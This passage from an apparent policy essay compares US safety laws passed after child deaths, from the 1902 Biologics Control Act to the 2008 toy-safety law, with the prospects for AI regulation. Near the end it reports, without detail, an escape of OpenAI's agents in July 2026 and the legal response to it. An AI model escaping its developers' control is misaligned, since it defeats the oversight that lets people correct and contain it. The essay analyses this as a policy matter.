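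But the 2008 law also raised the maximum penalty for a series of violations from about $1.8 million to $15 million, protected whistleblowers, let state attorneys general seek court orders, created a public database of reported injuries and required the agency to hire more staff. A law passed mainly to protect children thus strengthened enforcement for consumer products in general, though not beyond product safety. Small toymakers and sellers of used goods complained about the testing rules, and Congress loosened some of them in 2011.

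### What the broad laws had in common

The table puts the same questions to all eight cases.

| Law | What happened | What was ready | What the law did | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologics Control Act, 1902 | Children died after antitoxin and vaccine | Foreign laws to copy, but no bill | Licensed makers of a whole class of medicines | Proof that products worked |
| Refrigerator Safety Act, 1956 | Children suffocated | A simple design change | Required doors that open from inside | Old refrigerators; other products |
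| Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, 1938 | 105 people died from an untested medicine | A bill pending since 1933 | Required evidence of safety for new drugs | FDA control of advertising; food grades |
| 1962 drug amendments | Thalidomide caused birth defects | Kefauver's bill on prices | Required proof that drugs work; controlled trials | Most provisions on prices |
| Poison Prevention Packaging Act, 1970 | Young children swallowed medicines and chemicals | Packaging that children could not open | Allowed rules on packaging | Control over contents |
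| Consumer Product Safety Act, 1972 | Many kinds of injury, with no single scandal | A national commission's draft bill | Created an agency for consumer products | Guns, tobacco and products under other agencies |
| COPPA, 1998 | Websites collected children's data | An FTC recommendation on children | Required parental consent under 13 | Older teenagers and adults |
| Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act, 2008 | Lead in toys; several deaths | An existing agency that needed money and powers | Required testing of children's products; raised penalties in general | Independent testing of adult products |

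A prepared bill helps produce broad regulation only if the bill itself is broad. In 1938, 1962 and 1972, legislators already had bills that covered whole industries. In 1998 the FTC had also done preparatory work, but for a law about children, and Congress passed one. The Biologics Control Act is an exception. Congress had no bill before the deaths, but industry support and foreign precedents seem to have made up for that.

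Legislators have more reason to trust an agency with new powers when it has handled a disaster well, as the FDA did when it tracked down the elixir. A capable agency can also go further than the text of a law requires. Carpenter argues that after 1962 the FDA largely decided what "effective" meant. It made randomized trials, which assign patients to groups by chance so that the groups are similar, a normal part of developing a drug. The Consumer Product Safety Commission was much weaker in 2008, but its weakness became an argument for giving it more staff.

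The breadth of a law probably depends most on the kind of gap the deaths expose. The elixir case showed that nobody had to test *any* new medicine, so a rule covering all new medicines was the obvious answer. The refrigerator deaths showed that a latch was dangerous. They could also have supported testing all household products, but only through a longer argument, and Congress did not act on that idea for another 16 years.

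### The disasters that changed little

All of these cases are in the table because a law followed, so they can't show how often child deaths lead to laws. Herder (2023) warns in *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* that attention to one notorious drug can hide institutional problems that existed before it and remain after the reform. Counting only the disasters that people remember can hide such problems too.

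Campbell's 1937 statement includes some of the missing cases. Dinitrophenol, a weight-loss drug, had killed some people and blinded others, and was still doing so when he spoke. Cinchophen, a treatment for rheumatism, had caused fatal liver damage, and preparations containing radium had poisoned patients. These drugs exposed much the same gap in the law as the elixir, but none had led Congress to close it. The elixir killed its victims within a few weeks, which made the cause hard to dispute.

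In 1955, polio vaccine from Cutter Laboratories infected children with live virus, killing some and paralyzing others. The government reorganized and enlarged the office that checked vaccines, but Congress passed no comparable new law on drug safety. The 1902 law already required vaccine makers to have a license, so the main problem was how officials had used their powers. A prepared agency can therefore make a new law less likely as well as more likely.

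Even the elixir disaster only partly fits the usual story that public outrage over child deaths leads to broad regulation. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* counts 71 adults and 34 children among the dead. Asterisk, following Carpenter, says the victims were mostly Black men and that newspapers gave the story limited coverage until an official report drew attention to the death of a young white girl. Cavers thought the public hardly noticed the bill. *The New York Times* seems to have put it on the front page only once in five years, in a story about a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Five months after the law passed, consumer groups were still writing to the FDA asking what had happened to the bill.

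A better study would start with deaths instead of laws. Researchers could list every product that killed, for example, ten or more American children within a year, note which bills and agencies existed at the time, and track what Congress did over the next five years. Without such a list, the features that the broad laws share are plausible but unproven explanations for why they passed.

### How far the pattern fits AI

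Frontier advocates already have bills prepared, and several are pending in Congress. They can also point out that when Adam Raine began using ChatGPT, no American law required anyone outside OpenAI to check whether it was safe, either from encouraging suicide or from helping with biological weapons. But most legislators have defined the problem as children's contact with companion chatbots. Even Adam's Law requires companies to assess only risks to children, which makes it closer to the 2008 rules for toys than to the 1938 rule for drugs.

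No AI regulator is as well prepared as the FDA was in 1937. The FTC and state attorneys general can investigate AI companies, but they have few people who could judge whether a model gives dangerous help with a pathogen. New York's new office for frontier developers may come closest, but it has yet to show what it can do. There is also no accepted test for loss of control as simple as feeding a medicine to laboratory animals. The lack of a settled test makes it harder for legislators to write the requirement, but it is not a reason to wait, because the FDA helped create the methods for testing drugs after Congress gave it the power to demand evidence.

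The larger difficulty is that the scandal over teenagers' suicides concerns a different harm from the one frontier AI laws target. In 1938 Congress responded to the deaths by adding a clause that addressed their cause, but the bill's sponsors lost the fight over advertising. By that precedent, the suicides should lead to strong rules on chatbots but do little to help standalone frontier AI bills.

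The 1962 law is a more hopeful precedent, because a scandal about safety helped pass a requirement that drugs work. But the safety and effectiveness requirements applied to the same drug, and a company could send the evidence for both to the same agency. Catastrophic-risk and child-safety rules would also often apply to the same model, but they need different experts, and legislators can easily separate them, as they did in Illinois. Frontier rules could then be dropped, like Kefauver's provisions on prices, which the industry resisted and which had nothing to do with birth defects. The evidence from AI bills is mixed. Tennessee's combined bill passed one chamber unanimously, while Utah's never got a vote.

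Industry support could make broad regulation more likely. In 1902 vaccine makers accepted federal licensing because they feared losing their customers. Parents' lawsuits may give AI companies a similar reason to accept child-safety rules, as OpenAI did with Adam's Law. But a company does not need a law on biological weapons to win parents' trust in its chatbot.

The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 resembles the elixir case more closely than the suicides do, because it exposed a gap in frontier safety itself. The legal response is also a little like the seizure of the elixir, which was based on its misleading name rather than its toxicity. The FTC is using its consumer-protection powers to investigate, and eight states have cited OpenAI's unkept promise to fund safety research as evidence that it misled consumers. If judges reject these claims, legislators will see the gap much more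 easily. But the escape has affected the public much less than a child's death does, and most people in Engagious's focus groups had never heard of it.

Drug regulation could also improve after each disaster because the damage was limited. The FDA's inspectors collected the elixir bottle by bottle, in one case from a grave. Nobody could recall the weights of a dangerous model once people had copied them.
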